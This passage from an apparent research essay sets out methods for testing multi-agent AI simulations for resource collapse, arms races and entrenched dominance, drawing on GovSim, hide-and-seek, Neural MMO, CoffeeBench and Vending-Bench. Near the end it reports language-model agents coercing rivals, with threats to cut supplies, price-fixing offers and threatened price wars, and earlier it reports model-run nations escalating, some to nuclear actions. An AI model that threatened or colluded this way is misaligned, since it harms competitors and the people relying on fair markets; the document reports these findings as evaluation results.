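Slow collapse is still possible if agents scale their harvest to what is left. A group that always takes 55 percent of the pool shrinks it by a tenth each round. After twelve rounds 28 units remain and the group has survived the test, but the pool falls below 5 around round 29. At 51 percent the decline takes about 150 rounds. GovSim's standard metrics can detect this because they include over-usage, which counts harvests above the sustainable limit. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines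 over-usage with survival and other measures in a single score. Reporting it separately is more useful here, since a group with perfect survival and constant over-usage is probably heading for collapse.

### Twelve rounds against 120

Yuan and colleagues ran 120-round games, which make it possible to check what a longer horizon adds. All five agents used one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and could not communicate. Their proposed reasoning method, Theory of Scene, prompts each agent to work out a division of labour from the situation that all of them can see. In the fishery, groups using Theory of Scene kept the pool at capacity until the final rounds. Groups lost the pool earlier under two of the rival methods, one that has agents test hypotheses about the others' strategies and one that has them reject actions that rest on an arbitrary convention.

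The other two scenarios were harder. They produced the sudden one-round collapses that earlier suggested a constant hazard, with median failure times of 12 rounds in the pasture and 28 in pollution. If the hazard is constant, about 26 percent of pollution games should fail within 12 rounds ($1 - 2^{-12/28}$), and a set of ten pollution games should have a 95 percent chance of including at least one collapse in that time.

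For the separate 12-round games, Yuan and colleagues report the average share of rounds that each group survived, over 50 games per scenario. As a check, the table compares these averages with predictions based on the medians from the long games. The predictions use the same shape number $k$ as before, with a hazard that falls with age at $k = 0.5$, stays constant at $k = 1$ and rises at $k = 2$.

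| Scenario | Predicted, $k = 0.5$ | Predicted, $k = 1$ | Predicted, $k = 2$ | Observed (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 66% | 74% | 83% | 72.0% (4.8) |
| Pollution | 76% | 88% | 96% | 84.5% (4.3) |

In both scenarios, the constant hazard comes within one standard error of the observed value, while the rising hazard misses by more than two. The check gives no sign that these pools became more fragile with age, though it can't rule out a mild rise or fall in hazard, and the medians have some error of their own. The 12-round games had already ranked the scenarios correctly, with the fishery safest at 99.0 percent. For this failure, the extra 108 rounds mainly added chances for the same mistake to happen.

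A full pool drops below 5 units in a single round only if all five agents make the same mistake, dividing the whole pool by five when they should divide only half of it. An agent that does this takes 20 units instead of 10. If one agent makes the mistake, the group harvests 60 units and the pool regrows to 80. Even if four do, 10 units remain and double to 20. If the errors were independent, each agent would have to make one nearly half the time to produce a collapse rate of 2.4 percent per round, and the ordinary rounds are too steady for that. The errors must therefore be strongly correlated, presumably because identical models are reading the same scene. Mixing models might reduce this hazard more than improving any one of them, though Yuan and colleagues tested mixed groups only on a different task.

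Larger populations failed sooner. Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents from 5 to 100 while keeping the pool at 100 units. With 50 agents, groups using any of the six rival methods collapsed almost completely, while groups using Theory of Scene lasted more than half of the twelve rounds. Many agents made mistakes in the first round. Some asked for half the pool, which would be right for a lone harvester, and others expected heavy harvesting by other agents and tried to harvest before them. An investigator can find these errors by varying the number of agents, without running longer games.

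### Depletion in the final rounds

The fishery groups using Theory of Scene emptied their pool at the end of the 120 rounds, which was their best strategy because they knew when the game would finish. A survival curve drops in the same way after a genuine collapse, so the investigator has to check the stock just before the drop and how many rounds were left.

How much a known ending distorts behaviour depends on regrowth. In GovSim, a group that takes 50 units a round and then empties the pool in the twelfth collects 650 units instead of 600, a gain of about 8 percent. The slow fishery makes liquidation far more attractive. Over any period,

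$$\text{total harvest} = \text{starting stock} - \text{final stock} + \text{total regrowth}$$

Regrowth can't exceed 5 units a round, so a group can collect at most 160 units from a full fishery in twelve rounds, and 100 of those are the initial stock. A short test of a slow resource may therefore miss gradual collapse and give agents a good reason to cause a sudden one.

Koster and colleagues dealt with this by hiding the number of rounds from players and paying them only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one. They told players that money earned late in the game was less likely to count. With 40 rounds and a uniform draw, the first round always counts and the last counts one time in 40. The payment has to stop at the chosen round. If the experimenter instead paid for one round picked at random, the last round would count as much as any other, and players would be just as tempted to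 empty the pool in it.

Hiding the length still matters under this rule because a player who knows there are 40 rounds can work out that round 40 has only a 50 percent chance of counting if round 39 counts. Future rounds therefore lose value quickly near the end. In a later experiment, Koster and colleagues used a more even rule in which every game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

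That figure would be far too high for the slow fishery. A chance $p$ of ending after each round acts as a discount on the future, at a rate of $\delta = -\ln(1-p)$. A group that maximises its expected harvest will then draw the stock down to the level where one more fish left in the water adds $\delta$ to regrowth:

$$S^{*} = 50\left(1 - \frac{\delta}{0.2}\right)$$

With a 1 percent chance of ending, this level is about 47, close to the most productive stock of 50. At 5 percent it is 37. At 20 percent the formula gives a negative number, which means even a sole owner would do best to take everything at once. In the game that Koster and colleagues designed, each unit returned to the pool became 1.4 units, enough to outweigh a 20 percent risk of ending (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). The chance of ending therefore has to be well below the resource's growth rate, or the test itself will cause the collapse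 it is meant to detect.

An alternative is to keep the fixed ending and credit the group for what it leaves behind. If each fish in the water at the end counts as much as a fish caught, the group's score is the starting stock plus total regrowth, so the group gains nothing by emptying the fishery in the last round. Reinforcement learners need one extra reward at the final step, and language-model agents need a sentence in their instructions. The group's members still have conflicting interests, because an agent gets all the credit for a fish it catches but shares the credit with everyone else for a fish it leaves.

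## Testing for arms races

The apple-harvesting agents that Perolat and colleagues trained kept their skill with the beam through hundreds of resets. If they had stockpiled ammunition, every reset would have erased it.

An arms race can be a *skill race*, in which each side learns to counter what the other has learned, or a *stock race*, in which each side accumulates weapons, walls or equipment because the other has done so. Skill races appear in ordinary episodic training as long as the learners keep what they have learned from one episode to the next, but a stock race starts over at each reset.

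*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du et al., 2020) makes the same distinction for online games, where players gain a "soft" advantage from talent and a "hard numerical" one from levels and equipment. Agents in its world gain levels by using a skill, and higher levels make their attacks more accurate or their opponents' attacks less so. The world never reset during training. New agents took over the policies of dead ones, but presumably had to earn their levels again. Even in a persistent world, stocks can build up only during their owners' lifetimes unless successors inherit them.

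### Stocks that settle and stocks that run away

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began to model the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the equations that came out of this work, which describe the stocks $x$ and $y$ of two rivals:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - \alpha x + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - \beta y + h$$

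The numbers $k$ and $l$ give the strength of each side's reaction to the other's stock (this $k$ is not the shape number used for hazards). The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the fatigue and expense of keeping up a stock. The grievances $g$ and $h$ are what each side would add even if its rival had nothing. When both grievances are positive, the stocks settle if $\alpha\beta > kl$ and grow without limit if $\alpha\beta < kl$.

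Suppose that in every round each side adds 1 unit, adds more in response to its rival's stock, and loses 10 percent of its own stock to upkeep. The table shows each side's stock, calculated in continuous time.

| Starting stock | Reaction | After 20 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 25 | 2,680 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 16 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 174 | 8,140 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 84 | 51 |

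From a fresh start, stocks are still rising at round 20 in both a runaway race and one that would level off, so a final stock of around 20 units could come from either. Starting each side with 100 units quickly separates the two, because stocks climb in the runaway race and fall in the other. A seeded start can therefore reveal runaway, provided that agents given a large stock react as they would if they had built it up themselves.

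Short runs from a fresh start are also somewhat informative if the investigator records the stock every round. The net increase per round rises from 1 to about 1.5 units in the runaway race and falls from 1 to about 0.7 in the other. Richardson looked for the same pattern in the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give their combined spending as £199.2 million in 1909, then rising by £5.6 million, £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million in successive years. Plotted against total spending, the four increases lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. If the two alliances had equal coefficients, that slope estimates $k - \alpha$, and a positive value means a runaway race.

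In the example, the slope is only 0.02 or −0.02. If chance moves the average stock by about one unit each round, the slope estimated from a single 20-round run has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, too large to tell the two races apart. About 25 runs would reduce the error to 0.01 or less. Repeating a short test therefore helps here, unlike in the slow fishery, where every run was identical.

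Repetition doesn't reveal an arms race that starts only when stocks are already high. Suppose the two sides are on good terms, so that $g$ and $h$ are −1 instead of 1, and the reaction is 0.12. Starting from zero, neither side ever arms. Starting from 40 units each, both have disarmed by about round 80. Starting from 60 units each, they reach about 600 by round 200, because once both hold more than 50, each side's reaction to the other outweighs goodwill and upkeep combined. A test that starts without weapons would never show this race, however long it ran, unless an accident raised the stocks above 50. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quotes Richardson's conclusion that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

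The number of rivals also matters. Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable race even when every pair would be stable. With a reaction of 0.06 to each rival's stock and the original grievance of 1, two sides settle at 25 units each. With three sides, each reacts to two rivals' stocks, which doubles its total reaction to 0.12, and each reaches 2,680 units after 200 rounds. An investigator who tests agents only in pairs to save money could miss the race.

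The outcome also depends on what agents react to. If each side responds only to the gap between the rival's stock and its own, the stocks in the equations always level off. In the symmetric example the gap is zero throughout, so each side stops at 10 units however strongly it reacts. An investigator can test which rule agents follow by raising both stocks equally and checking whether the agents add more.

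Such interventions also solve a problem in research on real states. Smith points out that two countries' spending can grow exponentially without either reacting to the other, because of pressures inside each country or because both are responding to a third. In a simulator, the investigator can double one side's stock and measure how much more the other side adds.

Richardson's equations are more useful for designing tests than for forecasting. According to Smith, surveys have found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type in military data. Spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 gave more support, but the relationship seemed to break down around the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Agents that can negotiate or switch to a new kind of weapon may change how they react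 partway through a run, and estimates from the early rounds would then no longer hold.

### Nations played by language models

The best-known tests of escalation among language-model agents are about as short as the uninformative runs in the example. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight simulated nations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that arms-race dynamics emerged rapidly even from neutral starting conditions, and that all five models showed some form of escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a partial replication, describes the design, in which one model plays all eight nations for 14 simulated days, with ten runs per simulation.

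This is enough to show that a race can start, but not whether it will run away or settle. After 14 rounds in the example, each side has 16 units in the runaway case and 12 in the settling case.

The scoring also makes arms races harder to detect. Actions score from −2, for steps such as disarmament or peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. One nuclear action therefore outweighs 29 of the most peaceful ones, and a rising average may reflect a few extreme choices more than a steady build-up. Counting actions also measures what nations add to their stocks, not what they hold. In the settling race, each side's stock levels off at 50, but each side still adds 5 units per round to replace what it loses, so a count of arming actions would make the race appear never to stop.

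*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models through simulated nuclear crises. In 21 matches, no model chose an action with a negative value on the escalation ladder. When models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but made no concessions. Crisis moves differ from weapons stocks, but if agents also refuse to disarm, their stocks can shrink only through the upkeep or decay the designer has built into the world. With no losses ($\alpha = \beta = 0$), any positive reaction on both sides produces a runaway race. The designer should therefore run the test at several rates of upkeep before attributing the result to the agents.

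### Skill races that survive resets

The classic demonstration of a skill race under resets is a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated room with boxes and ramps. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of one to three hiders against teams of one to three seekers. Every episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent. After that, hiders earned a point at each step when all of them were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

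| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
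| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

The reset destroyed every shelter after 240 steps, but the arms race continued for hundreds of millions of episodes. Smith recounts how the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs compared the race between a fox and a rabbit in a single chase with the race between their lineages over evolutionary time. Likewise, an episode has to be long enough to contain the chase, but the race between lineages can continue across any number of episodes.

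Baker and colleagues had expected the last stage to be the one in which hiders learned to lock the ramps, but the seekers found a counter about 270 million episodes later. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a skill race has finished. An early end can also reflect limits on learning. The algorithm updated its network from large batches of experience, and runs with the two smallest batch sizes never reached the stage at which hiders lock the ramps. Training in less varied surroundings also produced fewer stages.

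Some late stages may reflect the simulator more than the agents. Seekers could ride boxes only because the simulator let them move themselves without touching the ground. Baker and colleagues also think that the possible strategies in this world are limited and that agents are unlikely to go beyond the six stages. In a richer world, the same kind of training might keep producing new strategies for longer.

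*The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) reports a skill race in a larger population, capped at 256 agents per map. The only reward was a penalty for dying. Agents first learned to forage and explore, and then to fight one another. Later they targeted computer-controlled characters that provided combat experience and equipment but did not fight back. More time does not guarantee a longer race, however. When Suarez and colleagues trained up to 1,024 agents on larger maps with a horizon eight times as long, a similar sequence appeared, but learning was less stable and further training made the policies worse.

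A more recent skill race takes place between programs. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game. The programs share one simulated memory, where any of them can overwrite another's instructions, and each tries to be the last one running. In every round, the language model repeatedly modified programs to find one that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. Each battle began afresh, so only the line of champions persisted.

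Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different human-written starting programs. Over successive rounds, the champions defeated or tied with a growing share of 317 human-written programs. Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not. The rate of change slowed partly because of the method, so the slowdown is not clear evidence that the race was settling down. When a champion has to beat all its predecessors, each new predecessor makes up a smaller share of the opposition. The old champions also never respond, so each lineage races only against its own past. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many programs evolve together as a next step.

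Resetting a world of language-model agents can erase their skill as well as their accumulated resources. *CodeClash* (2025) runs a tournament between programs that language models edit between rounds. The models' only explicit memory of earlier rounds is what they record in the code base. Restoring the original code after each round would therefore prevent an arms race, so an investigator studying skill should preserve the agents' notes, tools and code even if the map and weapons reset.

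### Why average reward misleads

In many competitive tests, the average reward does not show whether agents are improving. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the average across the two teams is zero whether they are beginners or experts. The average is also unrelated to skill in Core War under the scoring that Kumar and colleagues used. The programs still running at each step share a fixed amount of credit, so as long as at least one survives, the average score over the battle is 1 however good the programs are.

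In Neural MMO, average lifetime can even fall as agents become more capable. Lifetimes rose while agents were learning to forage, then dropped as they learned to fight, because each agent now had to survive among fighters. Suarez and colleagues showed the same effect without learning by comparing two hand-written programs, a forager and a combat program that used the same foraging rules but could also fight or flee. On small maps, among copies of themselves, the foragers lived for an average of 252 steps and the fighters for 77. In tournaments against mixed opponents, the combat program did better, with a skill rating of 1,500 compared with 900 for the forager. A difference of 100 points on that scale corresponds to a 95 percent win rate.

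Average lifetime is still a useful measure of the harm an arms race does. On small maps, trained agents lived for 132 steps without combat and 52 with it. The 80-step difference shows roughly how much worse off the population was when everyone could fight, but it doesn't mean that the fighters were less skilled. An investigator therefore needs at least two measurements, one of relative skill and one of the harm to each agent.

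### Progress or cycling

A learner that keeps beating its latest opponent may be improving, or it may be cycling through the same strategies. Suppose it moves from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so testing only against the previous version shows a win every time. Testing against all earlier versions reveals the cycle, because the fourth version ties with the first, loses to the second and beats only the third.

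Researchers can test for an arms race by saving policies at regular intervals and playing every saved version against every other. If the race is producing progress, later versions should beat most earlier ones, including those from long ago. If the agents are cycling, the results will contain triples in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Widespread losses by newer versions to older ones suggest that the agents have forgotten something or that training has become unstable, as it did on Neural MMO's large maps. A single skill rating can hide a cycle, since rock, paper and scissors would all have the same rating. Baker and colleagues note that ratings also do not show whether an improvement comes from a new strategy or from better execution of an old one, so they tracked how agents moved and locked objects as well.

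Training against an archive can reduce cycling. Kumar and colleagues found 77 percent fewer of these triples when programs had to beat as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. But once the archive is part of the training, beating it is no longer independent evidence of progress, so their comparison with 317 human-written programs matters. Programs that evolved to beat one particular opponent on average defeated or tied with only 27.9 percent of a similar collection, so success against familiar rivals can be very narrow.

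Archived opponents are harder to use in a large population because there is no obvious two-player match to run. In 2019, Suarez and colleagues adapted a practice from commercial online games, whose operators sometimes merge two servers. They trained populations capped at 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, merged them in pairs and compared how long agents from each side survived. Agents from the larger population always survived longer. The larger populations also had more separately learning groups, rising from one to eight, so the tournament alone cannot show whether the number of agents or the number of groups made the difference. An investigator can use the same method with an archive by merging, for example, the population saved at step 10,000 with the one saved at step 100,000.

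Researchers who merge two worlds also need to record how often the two populations meet, because populations that survive equally well after a merge may be equally skilled or may have avoided each other. Rivals that find separate niches can stop competing without either side winning. In the 2019 experiments, a single group tended to explore one long path, while eight groups spread into many shorter ones and used different parts of the map.

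In a persistent world, populations saved at different times differ in what they own as well as in what they have learned. An investigator can measure skill by having old policies play new ones with the same possessions, and can measure the effect of possessions by varying them while keeping the policies the same. If the new policies win only when they keep their accumulated weapons, the arms race has mostly been in accumulating weapons rather than in skill, and a test with resets would have missed it.

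### When a race counts as a failure

An arms race can leave everyone better off. Competition in Neural MMO led agents to explore more of the map, and the programs in Core War became more robust. Smith cites four reasons why people usually consider military races harmful: they risk war, waste resources, threaten other states and can breed militarism. Waste is the easiest of these harms to measure in a simulation, and it can be severe even without fighting.

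In the symmetric example, the two sides are always equally strong, so their relative score never changes. Suppose each has an income of 10 units per round. In the settling race, each side eventually spends 5 of those units on arms. In the runaway race, each spends all 10 by about round 46. Neither can then spend more, and both stocks of arms level off near 100. Because limited incomes make even a runaway race level off, an investigator who waits for explosive growth could mistake a race that has used up both sides' incomes for a stable one.

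It is better to set a limit on the burden beforehand. For example, a race could count as a failure once arms take more than 80 percent of each agent's income for ten rounds in a row while relative strength has barely moved. The investigator should also have changed one side's stock and confirmed that the other side responds. Under this rule, the runaway race crosses the limit around round 39 and the settling race never does. With a limit of 40 percent, the settling race crosses it too, around round 69.

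The limit should depend on what agents would have spent without the race. If neither side reacted to the other in this example, each would keep 10 units and spend 1 unit per round replacing losses. In the race that settles, each side therefore spends five times as much as it would without a race, and neither becomes stronger relative to the other. For skill races, the corresponding measures might be the steps agents use for defence, the computing time they use between rounds, or the years of life they lose compared with a population that cannot fight.

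## Testing for entrenched dominance

In the symmetric arms races above, both sides used more resources and neither got ahead. When one agent does get ahead, a test has to show whether its lead lasts and, if so, why. Dominance is entrenched when the lead lasts because being ahead helps the agent stay ahead, not because the agent is better than its rivals.

### How a lead maintains itself

Wealth can buy earning power. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulated coffee market whose firms are language-model agents, a roaster with $2,500 to spare can raise its daily capacity from 50 to 90 kilograms. Agents that hold territory can keep rivals out, as Perolat and colleagues' agents did by guarding regions with a single entrance. A good reputation attracts customers and partners, whose business gives an agent more chances to improve its reputation. An agent with power over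 the rules can change them in its own favour, as a large enough voting bloc could in the Emergence World town.

Some rules permanently exclude a player after one bad round. Under the proportional manager that Koster and colleagues tested on people, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, and so had nothing to return after that.

### Two agents who start equal

The Pólya urn is a simple model in which a lead makes further gains more likely. Two agents, A and B, start with one unit each. One new unit appears in every round, and each agent's chance of winning it equals its share of the units so far. If A wins the first, it holds two of the three units and has a two-thirds chance of winning the next.

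After $n$ rounds, A is equally likely to have won any number of units from 0 to $n$:

$$\Pr(k \text{ wins}) = \binom{n}{k}\,\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The fraction in the middle is the chance of one particular order of $k$ wins and $n-k$ losses, and the binomial coefficient counts the orders. In the long run, A's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. It averages 50 percent across many runs, but A ends up with more than 80 percent in a fifth of runs and B does in another fifth, so one agent holds over 80 percent in 40 percent of runs.

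The table compares the urn with two worlds in which holdings make no difference. In one, a fair coin flip determines who wins each unit. In the other, A is more skilled and has a 90 percent chance of winning each unit.

| What decides each unit | A's average share after 100 rounds | Runs with one agent above 80% after 10 rounds | The same after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings (the urn) | 50% | 36% | 40% |
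| A fair coin | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| A's greater skill | 89% | 74% | Nearly 100% |

Averaging A's score over many runs shows the effect of skill but doesn't distinguish the urn from the coin. An investigator can distinguish them by averaging the share of whichever agent finished ahead in each run. After 100 rounds, that average is about 75 percent with the urn and 54 percent with the coin.

Ten rounds are enough to show the inequality, but not to show that it lasts. In the urn, an agent that leads after 10 rounds ends up ahead in the long run 91 percent of the time. If the world resets every 10 rounds instead, each episode's leader is again a matter of chance. Leaving ties aside, the chance that the same agent leads ten episodes in a row is only 1 in 512. The investigator would see lopsided episodes but a fair contest overall. If the same agent does keep leading after full resets of the world,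 its lead must come from something the resets don't change, such as its skill or its memories.

### How much a lead is worth

The urn is a borderline case, because the leader's advantage is exactly proportional to its holdings. A more general rule gives A, with $a$ units against B's $b$, this chance of winning the next one:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \frac{a^{c}}{a^{c}+b^{c}}$$

| $c$ | Chance that a leader with 80 of 100 units wins the next | Long run |
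|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Both agents approach 50% |
| 1 | 80% | Shares settle at a level that varies between runs |
| 2 | 94% | One agent eventually wins every new unit |

Each observation for the middle column takes only one round. An investigator can start 100 one-round episodes with one agent holding 80 units and the other 20, and count how often the leader wins. This estimates the leader's chance of winning with a standard error of 4 or 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 67 from 80 percent. A seeded start can therefore reveal this kind of entrenchment if the seed includes everything that contributes to the leader's advantage. Copying the leader's money without its contracts or reputation would understate that advantage. Rivals might also unite against a leader, but only if the episode is long enough for them to organise.

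A lead can take much longer to become permanent where possessions wear out. Suppose two agents hold ten units each. In every round, one unit chosen at random wears out and a new one appears, which each agent wins with a chance equal to its share. The lead can change hands many times, but eventually one agent holds all twenty units, and the other can never win again because it has no share left. This takes about 270 rounds on average and almost never happens within the first 20.

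### Inequality is not entrenchment

Suppose four agents earn 100 units between them each month, with 70 going to one agent and 10 to each of the others. If the same agent earns the 70 every time, after four months it has 280 units and the others have 40 each. If they take turns, all four have 100. Monthly income is equally unequal in both cases, so one short episode can measure inequality, but an investigator has to compare who leads in different periods to measure entrenchment.

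A *rank correlation* makes that comparison for the whole population. The investigator ranks the agents by their earnings in two successive periods and calculates

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the change in an agent's rank and $n$ is the number of agents. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses, and it averages 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The ranking should use what agents earned in each period, not what they own. Savings carry over from one period to the next, so a ranking by wealth would stay fairly stable even if all earnings were luck.

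The correlation can also miss a dominant leader. If one of six agents stays on top while the other five reverse their order, $\rho$ is −0.14, which suggests a fluid society. The investigator should also record how long each leader lasts before another agent displaces it. Displacement needs a strict definition, such as staying behind a rival for ten rounds in a row. Otherwise, two nearly equal agents will seem to displace each other constantly. Runs that end with the original leader still ahead give only a minimum for the displacement time, but leaving them out would make leads look shorter than they are.

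Leads often last a long time even when being ahead brings no advantage. If a fair coin decides who gets each unit, the agent ahead halfway through a long run stays ahead for the rest of it about half the time. In the urn, that proportion approaches 100 percent as runs get longer. A displacement time is therefore informative only when compared with the times that luck alone would produce. The investigator can estimate those by simulating the same contest without the feedback.

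### Newcomers and confiscation

A more direct test is to introduce a newcomer with the same policy as the founders and the same possessions they started with. In the urn, a newcomer who arrives with one unit when the founders hold 100 can expect a long-run share of about 1 percent, although an even split would give it a third. But its expected share is the same whether the founders hold 50 units each or one of them holds 99, so a low share shows that arriving early was an advantage without showing that one agent dominates. To isolate the leader's effect, the investigator can put the same newcomer into a second world where the founders have the same total wealth, evenly divided. If the newcomer does better there, the concentration of wealth in the first world helps hold it back.

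Language-model agents are hard to match for skill, because a founder's notes hold what it has learned about this particular world. Giving the newcomer a copy removes that difference. But some notes, such as a list of suppliers' lowest prices, may be closer to possessions than to skill, so it is worth running the test both with and without those notes.

The investigator can also confiscate the leader's possessions and see whether it recovers. If only those possessions kept it ahead, its prospects afterwards should be no better than those of any other agent with the same holdings. A quick recovery suggests skill, or an advantage that the investigator failed to remove, such as reputation or a favourable rule. The loss itself may also do damage, for instance by bankrupting the leader, so the investigator should take the same amount from a follower in a matching run.

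Swapping the policies that control the leader and a follower is often a cleaner test than confiscating the leader's resources. The investigator saves the world's state, makes the swap, and continues the run. The lead came from the position if the rich position stays ahead under its new controller, and from skill if the original leader regains the lead from the poorer position.

A lead often reflects both skill and position, since a skilled agent can win it early and then keep it by position after a better rival arrives. Testing for this requires a newcomer that is stronger than the leader, which the investigator can confirm beforehand in matches from equal starts. If the newcomer can't catch up, position is keeping a weaker agent ahead. That is a clearer failure than a large gap in wealth, which may just mean the best agent is winning.

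### Markets run by language models

In CoffeeBench, language models run two farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. Every firm starts with $7,000. Sugiura and colleagues had each of eight models run Roaster A three times, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table gives the average final net income of the two roasters for some of the models and for two simple programs.

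| Controller of Roaster A | Roaster A | Roaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,900 | $2,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,400 | $3,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,600 | −$400 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,600 | $3,500 |
| Rule-based program | $3,200 | $10,300 |
| Program that does nothing | −$2,800 | $15,700 |

These large gaps are mainly evidence of skill. Roaster A had the same position and starting assets in every row, so the differences between rows come from whatever controlled it. In the first row, the same model ran both roasters, with more reasoning effort at Roaster A. When both ran at the same setting for 30 days, Roaster A still averaged $3,800 and Roaster B $2,800, although the roasters are symmetric by design. As with the urn, we can't tell from these averages whether the roasters finished close together in each run or whether one or the other dominated each time.

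The last row shows the value of having no competitor. As the only active roaster, Roaster B earned $15,700, while the two farmers and two retailers together earned about $1,600. No agent had to drive out its rival to get this position, but the figure suggests the incentive to try. Bargaining power mattered even with a competitor present. Claude Sonnet 5.5 bid an average of 15 percent below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2 to 9 percent for the other models. The farmers had only two roasters to sell to, and their prices fell. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer from the farmers. Total market earnings were $44,000 in Sonnet's runs and $54,300 in GPT-6 Astra's.

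CoffeeBench has few rules by which being ahead helps an agent stay ahead. A retailer that keeps a product in stock gains regular customers, who buy an extra half a kilogram a day for each consecutive day it stays in stock, but the gain stops at 5 kilograms and disappears after one sold-out day. A newcomer could reach the same maximum in ten days. The models running Roaster A tried to buy the capacity upgrade only once in 24 runs. Each retailer also has a hidden loyalty multiplier, drawn between 0.85 and 1.15 and fixed for the run. At equal prices, a retailer with a multiplier of 1.15 gets 57.5 percent of the customers who compare prices when its rival has 0.85. That advantage would raise a rank correlation even though it comes from neither skill nor earlier success.

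Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena puts competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. In his talk *Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson listed it at 2,000 turns and the other benchmarks he compared at 175 or fewer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a round in which GPT-6 Sol won three of four games. The models' balances were $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

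Four games are too few to prove much. If three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of the four games a third of the time. Skill is still a likely explanation, because GPT-6 Sol also earned the most when each model ran a machine alone, averaging $14,428 over six runs against $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won an earlier round by charging less than its rivals.

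Other models tried to use a commercial advantage to control competitors. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. The business outlet Inc. Russia reported that Claude Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts if they set retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. The instructions may have encouraged such tactics. A web page titled *Andon Labs* quotes a prompt telling the agents that only the most profitable would keep operating after a year.

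These attempts at control don't show that a lead became entrenched. In the round with Opus 5, the agents agreed not to sell drinks below $2.15, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. A lead in sales gives little protection when customers switch sellers over one cent. According to TechFeed, Opus finished that round with about $7,000, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 and well ahead of Kimi K3's $3,200. Final balances can't show whether the lead changed during the year or whether Kimi K3 could have recovered.

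A rule that rewards past success also doesn't guarantee that a lead will keep growing. In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had agents run an online store for 365 simulated days, with better ratings bringing in more orders. Average ratings ranged only from 3.73 to 4.09 across 16 combinations of model and software. Human players averaged 3.98 but finished with more than three and a half times the assets of the best combination, so reputation probably explains little of the gap in assets. The benchmark also cannot test dominance, because each store operates without rival agents.

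CoffeeBench did not measure displacement or the success of newcomers, and the Arena results are final balances and games won. Both sets of results measure a final wealth gap. Perolat and colleagues came closer to measuring entrenchment by tracking how long the first agent to defend a region kept its lead during training.

CoffeeBench could support further tests of entrenched dominance at little cost. Sugiura and colleagues released the full record of their runs, so anyone can rank the two roasters by income each month without new simulations. A newcomer test would need new runs, which cost an average of $124 each. The same model would control both roasters at the same setting, but one roaster would enter the market on day 30, with the usual $7,000 and starting stock. The investigator would compare the two roasters' incomes over the remaining 60 days, which include the festival that quadruples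 demand from day 40 to day 53. Because Roaster A seems to have a slight advantage, each roaster should be the late entrant in half the runs. If entering first made no difference, the earlier entrant would earn more in about half the runs, and the chance of it earning more in all of ten runs would be 1 in 1,024.

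## Testing for drift as agents enter and leave

Adding a late entrant to CoffeeBench would show whether newcomers can compete. Newcomers can also change how a whole population behaves. For example, a group that harvests lightly may harvest heavily once other agents replace its members.

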